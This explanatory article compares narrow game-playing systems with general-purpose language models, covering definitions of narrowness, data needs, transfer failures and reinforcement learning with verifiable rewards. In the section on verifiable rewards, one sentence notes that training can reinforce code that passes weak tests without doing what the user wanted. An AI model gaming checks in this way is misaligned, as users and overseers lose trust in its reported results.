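# The Narrowness of Current AI Systems: Breadth of Skill, Data Needs and Complex Reasoning Compared with People

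## What it means to call an AI system narrow

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that is competent in only one task or domain, or that people must re-adapt for each new one. Its opposite is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Until recently almost every working AI system was narrow, so people commonly described AI systems as doing one task, needing far more data than a person ever encounters, and being weak at complex reasoning. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) made much of this case in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where he described the systems of the time as task-specific and brittle, and said they needed large amounts of data and researchers' help with each new task.

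As of December 2026, the leading models can do a great many tasks, though some better than others, and they still learn from far more data than any person encounters. AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures but fails some questions that most people find easy.

How well the word "narrow" still fits AI systems depends on its definition, and the definitions in use conflict. Several of them depend on how a system acquires its abilities, and most current systems acquire theirs when a neural network is trained.

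### Neural networks, training and use

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its parameters, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The first layer receives numbers that represent an input, such as pixels, chess pieces or words, and the last layer produces numbers that represent an answer. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, typically has billions of parameters or more.

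Nobody sets the parameters by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them. At each step a training program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a measure of how far the network's predictions were from the correct ones. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for every parameter, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The program moves each parameter *w* a short way downhill:

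new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (slope of the loss with respect to *w*)

The learning rate, *η*, sets the size of the step. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that people usually choose and that the training step does not adjust.

A language model works on tokens, units of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict the next token of a vast body of text and other data. If the model gives a probability *p* to the token that comes next, the loss is −ln *p*. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Developers usually add further stages. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on examples of a particular kind of work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely.

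After training, the parameters normally stay fixed. Given a user's text, called the prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model can still learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect ends with the session.

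### Confinement to one task

In its textbook sense, "narrow" describes an AI system's scope. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel used the term for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra or theorem-proving. The classic example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Engineers could not have applied it to another kind of problem without substantial reprogramming.

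This works as long as everyone agrees on how large an "area" is. Even driving is hard to count as a single area. A Waymo self-driving car has to plan routes, avoid obstacles and follow traffic rules, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat driving as a bundle of tasks. Language is much harder to count as one area. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, points out that a modern language model translates, summarises, answers questions and writes code. Calling that model narrow because all of these tasks involve "language" makes an area so broad that it excludes nothing, but calling it general loses the contrast that the two terms were meant to draw.

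### Who does the adapting

Kriuk defines narrowness by who makes the changes when circumstances change, rather than by how many tasks a system can do. A system is narrow if a person has to act on it from outside whenever its circumstances call for different behaviour. An image classifier that engineers must retrain for a new kind of photograph is narrow. A language model is mostly narrow too, because people write its prompts, fine-tune it and build the software that looks up documents for it. Kriuk treats the practice of prompt engineering as evidence of narrowness. Under this definition, capability has no fixed connection with narrowness, so a very capable system can be very narrow.

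The definition allows degrees, and Kriuk offers an index for them:

*α* = (1 − *h* / *h*<sub>max</sub>) × *ρ*

Here *h* is the average number of settings that people must choose to apply the system to a task from a given collection, *h*<sub>max</sub> is the same average for a system that people tune by hand for each task, and *ρ* is the system's performance as a share of the hand-tuned system's. If a hand-tuned system needs 50 settings and another system needs 5 and performs 90% as well, the second system scores (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.81. A system that needed no settings and performed 95% as well would score 0.95, and Kriuk would regard it as an enormous achievement even if a hand-tuned system did better on every task. Kriuk admits that the index is crude and that designers could game it by moving their choices into the training stage. The monograph is a theoretical argument and reports no new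 benchmark results.

The proposal does not handle prompting clearly. Kriuk lists in-context learning among the ways a system can reconfigure itself, so when a user types a request and the model responds suitably, that can count as either outside adaptation or self-reconfiguration. If stating the task counts as outside adaptation, an employee who takes instructions is narrow too. Kriuk also objects that a language model with 70 billion parameters cannot turn itself into a decision tree (a simple chain of tests on the input) when a problem suits one. That is true of the network, but a model that writes code can write a decision tree and, given the right tools, run it. The definition works better where engineers have to retrain or rebuild something before a system can take on new work.

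### Breadth as a scale

Other researchers still count tasks but replace the yes-or-no verdict with levels. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed "Levels of AGI" in *Position*. They separate performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. They grade performance finely but give generality only two values, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality also comes in degrees, and they grade it too. Lassiter and Bent (2026) set the schemes side by side in *Defining AI Agents*.

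| Level | Performance (Morris and colleagues) | Breadth (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | No ability in any domain |
| 1 | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones |
| 2 | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | At least the 90th percentile | Several domains that draw on different cognitive abilities |
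| 4 | At least the 99th percentile | The majority of human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Better than every person | The entire suite of human cognitive tasks |

The 2023 scheme rates a system as general at a given performance level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few is not enough. The system must also be able to learn new tasks and ask a person for help when needed, but it does not have to do physical work.

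Neither scale comes with a ready-made test. Morris and colleagues call their own placements approximate and say that firm ones would need a standard set of tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their levels, reports that three years later, existing tests still do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. It proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities as a first step.

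The top of either scale is roughly what people mean by AGI, though definitions vary a good deal. The term dates from a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it a few years later for machines that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which leaves out any ability without a clear market value. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models already were AGIs because breadth was what mattered. Morris and colleagues answered that breadth without reliability is not enough.

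*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts most of these definitions by two questions. The first is whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: all tasks, all tasks people can do, or only the important tasks in either group.

### Skill and the learning of skill

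Chollet defines intelligence in terms of learning, as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. A system's priors are the knowledge and assumptions it starts with, before it receives the data in question.

All these conditions are needed because a programmer can raise a program's score at a game without improving its ability to handle anything new, either by writing knowledge of the game into it or by giving it practically unlimited practice. People are not born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used some broader ability to learn it. A program built for chess got its skill from its designers and its practice games, so its skill is not evidence of any broader ability. If two learners began with the same knowledge and reached the same standard, one after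 500 games and the other after ten million, the first would rank far higher under the definition.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, has adopted this view and defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. By that standard, whether a model is general depends partly on how much data it needs, which the textbook definition does not mention.

### A chess program beside a chatbot

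Stockfish is a chess program that no human player can beat. It is narrow by the textbook definition, and also by Kriuk's, because a programmer would have to rebuild it before it could do anything else. Morris and colleagues classify it as narrow, at their top level of performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not grade a chess program, but they give AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, level 1 for breadth, and Stockfish would presumably get the same level. For Chollet, its strength at chess is not a measure of its intelligence.

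Whether a chatbot counts as narrow depends on the definition. It is hard to call one narrow in the textbook sense, but Kriuk would call it mostly narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 level 3 for breadth. They gave the same level to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later and more capable model with access to software tools, which suggests that the levels are coarse. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as general, but at the lowest level of performance. They rated it competent at short essays and simple code, but no better than "emerging" at most things, including mathematics. The mathematics rating is long out of date. Exam results can't show whether a chatbot is narrow under Chollet's definition, because its skill may have come from pretraining, just as a chess program's comes from practice games. That would require testing the chatbot on tasks unlike anything in its training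 data and measuring how much help and practice it needed.

One writer may call a language model narrow and another call it general even though they agree on every fact about what it can do.

### Whether people are general

All of these comparisons treat people as the model of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, reject this. They argue that evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world, and that people mistake this range of abilities for full generality because they cannot perceive what lies outside it. People find walking easier than chess, though chess is the easier of the two for computers. The paper's best example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. He is about as good at chess as a human can get, yet ordinary computers play far better. On this view, people in general are bad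 at chess, and Carlsen is good only compared with other people.

The natural reply is that human generality means being able to learn almost any human trade, whether medicine, plumbing or advanced mathematics, not being good at everything without training. Goldfeder and colleagues call this circular, because it chooses the tasks by looking at what people do and then counts people as general for covering them. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk pressed a stronger version in December 2025. They said that the argument against human generality confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

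Both sides have a point, but they are judging people against different sets of tasks. People are certainly specialists when compared against all computable problems, but so is every other system. They have an unusual range across the work that human societies need, which is the relevant comparison for whether a machine could take over a job. The Carlsen example also concerns depth more than breadth. It shows that the limit of human performance at chess is low, but the same person could still learn carpentry, which Stockfish cannot do.

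Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AI should specialise too. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, a result that no single learning method works best on every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. It leaves open how well one system could do across human tasks, which are far fewer and more orderly. They also expect a system that handles both protein folding and laundry folding to do worse on proteins than a specialist system, unless the broad system specialises internally, for example by routing each task to a different part of the network. A user would still see one system doing both jobs. In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any task people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns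 new skills. This is close to Chollet's position, except that they see no reason to keep human performance as the standard.

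## Systems trained for a single task

Between 2015 and 2019 DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns, published game-playing systems that matched or beat strong human players. DQN played Atari video games, AlphaGo and AlphaZero played board games, and AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft II. Unlike Deep Blue, they learned their skill instead of having it programmed in. They were still narrow, because DeepMind had to train a new network for each game. The leading models of 2026 work differently.

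### How DQN learned to play

DQN, short for deep Q-network, learned to play Atari games using only the picture on the screen, the joystick movements and the score. Its designers did not tell it the rules. Papernotes' *Nature DQN* describes the input as a stack of four frames, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels. Several frames together show which way things are moving. For each possible action, the network produced one number, *Q*, estimating the points the player would collect after taking that action, with later points counting for less than immediate ones.

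Playing and learning ran in a loop:

1. The network receives the current frames and computes *Q* for every action.
2. The program usually takes the action with the highest *Q*. Now and then it takes a random one, so that it also tries actions it currently rates low.
3. The game returns a reward, based on the change in the score, and the next frames.
4. The program stores what it saw, what it did, the reward and what came next in a memory that holds a million frames.
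5. It draws a random batch from this memory and adjusts the network's parameters so that the estimates fit the batch better.

Nobody supplies the correct value of *Q*, so the program has to construct a target for it:

*y* = *r* + *γ* × max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*⁻(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and *a*′ stands for each action available there. *Q*⁻ is the estimate from a slightly older copy of the network. The discount *γ* is a number just below 1 that makes later points count for less.

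Suppose the network gives "jump right" a *Q* of 5. The program jumps, earns a reward of 1, and reaches a situation where the older copy gives the three available actions values of 4.2, 6 and 3.1. If *γ* is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so the estimate was 1.94 too low. If the loss is half the square of this error, and increasing one parameter *w* by 1 would raise *Q* by 0.5, the slope of the loss with respect to *w* is −1.94 × 0.5 = −0.97. With a learning rate of 0.01, *w* goes up by 0.0097, which raises *Q* by about 0.005. The program adjusts every other parameter in the same way and repeats the procedure millions of times.

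Because the target includes the value of the next situation, credit for a reward gradually spreads to the moves that led to it. A jump that earns no points still gets a high target if it leads to a place where points are close. But the program must first find some reward by chance, and DQN scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare.

The memory and the older copy both keep training stable. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a network that learned from them in order would keep adjusting to whatever had just happened. To avoid this, the system draws its training examples at random from stored experience, as did an earlier version introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance fell severely when the researchers disabled this random sampling. The older copy, which the program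 updates only periodically, keeps the training target from changing every time the network's parameters change.

### Search and self-play

DQN chose each action from a single pass through the network, without looking ahead. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the older design of chess programs such as Deep Blue, which combine a search function that looks ahead with an evaluation function that scores the positions it reaches. Go has too many possible continuations for exhaustive search, and from 2006 Go programs improved by sampling only some lines of play, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo combined this method with neural networks and beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

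AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, without the human games that AlphaGo had learned from. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. The search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to explore and the forecasts to evaluate the positions they lead to. AlphaZero then plays a move that the search rated highly. When the game ends, training adjusts the network to predict both the search's move ratings and the actual result. The improved network strengthens the next search, which produces better games to learn from.

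AlphaZero depended on an exact simulator of each game. Its designers supplied the rules, so the program could try out any move and get the correct resulting position. The same algorithm learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but DeepMind trained a separate network for each.

### How much practice the systems needed

The best-known comparison with people is in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake and colleagues, 2016). DeepMind trained DQN on 200 million frames of each of 49 games, or about 924 hours of play per game. The professional games tester it was compared with had about two hours of practice on each, though the tester had probably played some of them before. DQN therefore had almost 500 times as much experience, and it also replayed each frame from memory about eight more times. It reached human level or better on 29 of the games.

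Lake and colleagues examined one of DQN's failures, *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. After 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than 10% of what the professional did. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but they also learned slowly. The 83% version was below 3.5% after two hours, when random play gets about 1.5%, and had reached 46% after 231 hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and then matched or beat the professional's average within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. The trial was informal and compared their single best games with an average over 30 sessions, but this is far from enough to explain the difference in learning speed.

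A reviewer of the paper objected that the comparison was unfair, because people come to a new game with years of experience while DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines that learn like people would also need to bring prior knowledge to new tasks.

AlphaZero needed tens of millions of games. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes puts the figure at 40 million in a comment on the web forum LessWrong. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

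AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from 971,000 human games, according to DeepMind's paper. At roughly ten minutes a game, that is about 18.5 years of continuous play. AlphaStar then improved by playing against versions of itself until it reached Grandmaster, the top league of human players. The paper does not report how many years of play this second stage took.

The LessWrong essay on which Byrnes was commenting estimates 13,300 years. It starts from DeepMind's description of 12 training setups that ran for 44 days, each processing about 50,000 game steps a second. The system used each step twice, so the essay counts 25,000 new steps a second, and it takes a step to last 0.369 seconds of game time:

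12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 420 billion seconds

The total covers all 12 setups, so each had about 1,100 years of play. A different estimate, in *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, is 60,000 years. Both figures are far more than any person could play, but they differ too much for either to count as a measurement.

Later learning methods such as EfficientZero and Dreamer need much less play because they learn a model of the game and practise in that model.

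### Why the skill did not transfer

DQN's learning method worked on dozens of games, but what it learned in one was of little use in another. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) noted that AlphaGo, similarly, could not play even checkers without retraining. In this period, researchers mostly had methods that could be applied to many games rather than single trained networks that could play many games.

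One reason is that DQN's parameters encode a single reward. Every *Q* value is a forecast of points under one scoring rule, so a new goal makes the forecasts wrong. Lake and colleagues list other goals that someone could pursue in *Frostbite*, such as getting as close as possible to 300 points without going over, touching every ice floe exactly once, dying as quickly as possible, or beating a friend by only a little. A person could start on any of these after one sentence of explanation, whereas DQN would have needed a new reward function and a new round of training.

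The range of inputs was just as limited. Training fits the network's parameters to the pictures that one game produces, and does not ensure sensible output for other kinds of pictures. If a programmer turns the white ice floes in *Frostbite* red, a person still sees ice floes, but the network receives pixel values that its parameters were never adjusted to handle. A network can also score well by memorising a long series of moves from one starting point, but the *Frostbite* scores came from a test designed to rule this out.

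Lake and colleagues claimed, without testing it, that changes of colour or goal would ruin DQN's play. Farebrother and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2018, moving trained networks between modes of the same Atari game (cited in Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*). A new mode can change the rewards, opponents or rules while leaving most of the game the same, yet the switch could make a network fail. Tests on Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels for 16 simple games, also showed a gap between performance on training levels and on new ones.

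Researchers have since trained single networks on many games, with partial success. In a 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues compared 120 training configurations that differed in the amount of data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model. They found that skill with the interface carried over widely, while knowledge of a particular world helped in that world and similar ones but did little in very different ones. So a network can learn to steer a character with a keyboard and mouse and use that skill in many games, but it still has to learn what matters in each.

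### Language models and unfamiliar games

In 2026 the computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues at New York University argued that large language models still cannot play a game they have not seen before, although they seem better placed than single-task systems because they have been trained on text about a great many games and can follow instructions. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the researchers' verdict that a language model attempting such a game faces "almost certain failure".

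*Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, an account from Togelius's engineering school, NYU Tandon, summarises the paper's argument about each of the main approaches. Reinforcement learning produces systems that are expert in the exact situations they trained on, but a change in colours or positions can make them fail. Search is more general, but it needs a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games do not provide. Language models train mainly on text, with few sequences of game states and actions, and they lack a good way to build up knowledge over many hours of play. When they succeed at a well-known game, they often rely on software that people wrote for that game to interpret the screen, keep notes and carry out moves.

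The evidence for this is uneven. Popular Science reports that one kind of reinforcement learning agent may need four million keyboard actions, or about 37 hours, to finish a game, while people usually work out even entirely new mechanics in under 10 hours. Finishing a game is different from understanding its mechanics, and even if the two times are comparable, the gap is only about fourfold, compared with several hundredfold for DQN.

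*AI GameStore* (2026) tested language models on 100 generated games, and on most of them the best models scored less than 10% of the human average. Togelius worked with Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) on a similar test, *GVGAI-LLM*, which uses a special language for describing games so that researchers can keep writing new ones. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he says that language models all failed a game benchmark he had updated for them.

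Some of the failure is due to slow responses. In a comparison by Luo and colleagues on four sets of games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 52 points when the game paused while it chose an action, and 17.6 when the game kept running. A far smaller model built for game control dropped only from about 34 to 29.5. The larger model was better at choosing actions, but the situation had often changed by the time it responded. A low score in a live game is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the game.

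The point about custom software holds up better. In 2026 four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon defeated the Ender Dragon, the final boss of *Minecraft*, in a single run of about 27 hours. They controlled their characters through a programming library instead of a keyboard and mouse, and *Minecraft* is a familiar game. But they played by writing 2,783 programs, which complicates another part of the argument. Togelius and colleagues treat coding as one more game that models have mastered through heavy training, because it has clear rules and quick feedback. If coding is a game, it is unusual because models can use their skill at it to play other games.

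The claim that models will almost certainly fail also describes them at only one point in time. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, tests the claim more directly, and the leading models of late 2026 do far better on it than the claim suggests.

Togelius and colleagues propose a harder test. A system would have to play and win any of the 100 most popular games on Steam, an online games store, or on Apple's App Store, with no earlier training on them and in about the time a person would need. They say that nobody is seriously attempting this. The test favours people because, as they note, designers fit games to human abilities and common sense. Goldfeder and colleagues would object to using human abilities as the standard. Still, the test would measure whether a system can learn each game with about as much practice as a person needs, which DQN's scores could not.

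## Why general-purpose models are uneven, and how unevenness is measured

The leading models of 2026 each use a single set of parameters to write programs, translate letters and answer questions about tax law, whereas DeepMind had to train a new network for each game. This breadth comes from training in several stages, as does much of the unevenness, because the later stages improve some skills far more than others.

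### How one model came to do many tasks

General-purpose models get most of their breadth from pretraining. A language model learns to predict the next token in text that includes recipes, court judgments, computer programs and worked algebra exercises. Learning grammar alone won't get the loss very low, because predicting the last line of a worked sum takes some arithmetic, and predicting the second half of a bilingual page takes some knowledge of both languages. The text already contains these tasks, so developers don't have to choose them.

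The model also needs some indication of which task the user wants. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with about 175 billion parameters, showed that the prompt could provide this through in-context learning. If a prompt lists a few English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and ends with another English word, the most probable continuation is that word's French equivalent. GPT-3 could therefore switch tasks after a few lines of text, without the further training DQN would have needed for each new goal.

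GPT-3 was already uneven. It did well on complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic (Morris, Altman and colleagues, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, 2026).

After pretraining, developers train the model to be useful in conversation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the name to a 2024 paper by Lambert and colleagues and describes the method as the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining.

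### One round of training with verifiable rewards

The method works wherever software can check whether an answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples. Algebra software or a proof checker can verify mathematics, automatic tests can check code, a database can confirm a fact, and a game ends in a win or a loss.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 training environments, each with a problem generator and a program that checks the answers. For Sudoku, the checker only has to apply the rules to a completed grid. For calculus, the generator creates a function and differentiates it, and the model has to recover the original from the derivative, so the checker never has to integrate anything.

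A widely used algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. One round goes roughly as follows:

1. The training program gives the model a problem.
2. The model attempts it several times, say eight. The software picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so the attempts differ. Each one includes any reasoning that the model writes out before its answer.
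3. The checker gives each attempt a reward *r*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The program compares each reward with the average for the group. The result is the attempt's advantage, *A*.
5. The program adjusts the parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable.

The advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

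If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. In simplified form, every parameter *w* then changes like this:

new *w* = old *w* + *η* × average of (*A*<sub>i</sub> × slope of ln *p*<sub>i</sub> with respect to *w*)

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the whole of attempt *i*, and *η* is the learning rate. The sign is plus because training now maximizes reward instead of minimizing a loss. The full objective usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's original probabilities.

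Every step in an attempt receives the same reward. If a correct solution includes unnecessary steps, the update makes those steps more probable too. It takes many attempts for training to separate the steps that helped from those that did not.

The model also learns nothing from a round in which every attempt fails, because all the rewards equal the average, so every advantage is zero and the parameters don't change. If a model solves a certain problem once in a thousand tries, eight attempts have a less than 1% chance of including a success, while a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance. The method therefore strengthens what the model can already do occasionally, and can do little when the model never succeeds.

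Problems that are too easy are equally useless, because every attempt succeeds. To address both issues, Zeng and colleagues started each environment at its easiest level and added a harder one whenever the model got at least 90% of answers right at the current top level. In a sorting task, for instance, the lists became longer. When they kept the problems easy throughout, the share the model could still learn from eventually fell to zero.

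The reward is also only as reliable as the check behind it. If the tests are weak, a program can pass them without doing what its user wanted, and training will still reinforce it.

### Which skills improve fastest

Mathematics and programming suit this method, and models have improved quickly at both. In *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Metz (2026) contrasts them with creative writing and philosophy, where good and bad are harder to define. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a survey by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), found that AI had overtaken experts mainly on tasks that were bounded, well specified and easy to evaluate. In late 2023, the best model scored 39% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while experts scored 65%. Models passed the experts within about a year.

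Developers can still use a reward model to train skills that no program can check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared human-preference rewards with verifiable rewards, using the same number of training prompts and the same optimisation method. Verifiable rewards improved reasoning, but their benefit to open-ended conversation levelled off far below what preference training achieved. Preference training on open-ended prompts also brought large gains in reasoning and coding. So the ease of checking explains some of the unevenness, but developers' choices about what to train on also matter.

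The remaining weaknesses of the newest models fit this picture fairly well. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, found the gaps mostly in taste and judgment. The reviewer asked the model to make an enjoyable version of a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It first produced an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course website with tests. The model did not notice the problem, though it fixed the site in minutes once he complained. It is harder to write a program that detects tedium than one that checks dates and quotations.

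In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that easy checking is not enough for models to improve quickly at a task. Models had made slow progress at computer use, which means operating ordinary websites and applications, even though it is easy to check whether, for example, a parcel was ordered. Patel's explanation is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of the model can attempt it in parallel from exactly the same starting point.

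Software projects meet this condition. A developer can copy a project with a missing feature a thousand times and set an agent to work on each copy. But Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. Companies can build imitations of popular websites, but Patel says this takes a lot of labour. Other causes of the lag he mentions include a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and the space video takes up in a model's input.

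AI has become better at operating computers since Patel wrote. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Patel expected rapid progress once AI could build the imitation websites itself, so these results are consistent with his explanation. They don't confirm it, because we can't tell from the scores alone how OpenAI achieved the improvement.

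His argument is stronger for work that nobody can repeat under the same conditions. A company founder or an election candidate may wait years for the result, and the world has changed by the next attempt. The kind of training described above would need thousands of attempts from the same starting point to show which decisions mattered.

### The market in expert-written training data

Reinforcement learning can help only if a model already succeeds sometimes, so developers buy examples of good work. Patel's earlier essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes the companies that supply them, such as Mercor and Surge. These companies have advertised for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and management consultants to draft market research. The experts complete sample tasks, explain their reasoning and write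 rubrics, lists of points for grading an answer. Rubrics let developers reward work that has no single correct answer, but someone has to write them for each kind of task.

Patel says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year, though these are his own figures and he gives no breakdown. He adds that a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice, while a model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times during training.

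If he is right, a model's strengths partly reflect what its developer paid for. A company will commission data on accounting before data on an obscure craft, and a user who sees only the finished model can't tell which skills the company commissioned data for.

Patel also argues that data has driven recent progress more than better training methods have. He cites an estimate that models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones by only four months, and says rivals can train on a leading model's answers but can't copy its developer's methods that way. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model's answers reflect everything that made the model good, including its training methods. A rival that trains on those answers therefore benefits from the methods without knowing what they were.

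### General skill or a patchwork

AI companies now train models on many environments. Patel says they are betting that a model that practises millions of checkable tasks across thousands of varied environments will pick up general problem-solving habits, such as recovering from mistakes and making progress on a vague assignment. The model could then apply these habits to work for which no environment exists. He doubts that this has happened so far, and likens the models to a monster with "a billion grafts of carefully constructed examples sewn together". Chollet similarly told Metz that AI has many different skills but no general intelligence.

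The best experimental support for the bet comes from Zeng and colleagues. They set aside 50 of their environments for testing and trained four small models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others, using the same training set-up each time. Every increase in the number of training environments raised scores on the 50 test environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the benefit came from variety, not the quantity of data.

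They also took a model that had stopped improving on its original training data and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six standard tests of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. More training on the original data, using over three times as much computing, raised the average by 0.49 points. Similarly, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that 20,000 artificial problems spread over four environments raised a model's mathematics scores more than 25,000 real programming-contest problems did.

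But the unfamiliar tasks in the first experiment were still fairly similar to the familiar ones. The 50 test environments were a random selection from the same suite, built by the same team, and all of them posed self-contained problems in text. Running a project in an office differs from these tasks much more than they differ from each other.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested larger changes between training and testing. They trained a model in one of five environments and then tested it in all five. The environments differed in their rules, kinds of feedback and permitted actions. The table gives the results for the larger of their two models, which had about 7 billion parameters.

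| Training environment | Gain in that environment (points) | Average gain in the other four (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items, based on *Minecraft*) | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| AlfWorld (household tasks described in text) | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 21.8 | −3.2 |

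Across the two models, training added between 15 and 79 points in the environment used for training, but only a little over 3 points on average in others. Some transfer was larger. Practice with the search engine raised the shopping score by 18 points, because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Training on BabyAI, however, cut the shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers concluded that the model had come to depend on the list. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) likewise found that training agents in one environment often made them worse in others.

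Transfer between domains can also be lopsided. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in one of four domains and calculated how much accuracy it could statistically guarantee in the others. Training on mathematics raised the guarantee everywhere, by up to 25.9 points in general reasoning, but training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the guarantee for mathematics by 4 points.

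These findings conflict less than the two camps suggest. A model trained in one environment learns many habits that work only there, and those habits help less often as more environments are added. Xi and colleagues saw signs of this themselves. Training on several environments gave good results in all of them, and a model that learned TextCraft after WebShop kept nearly all of its shopping skill.

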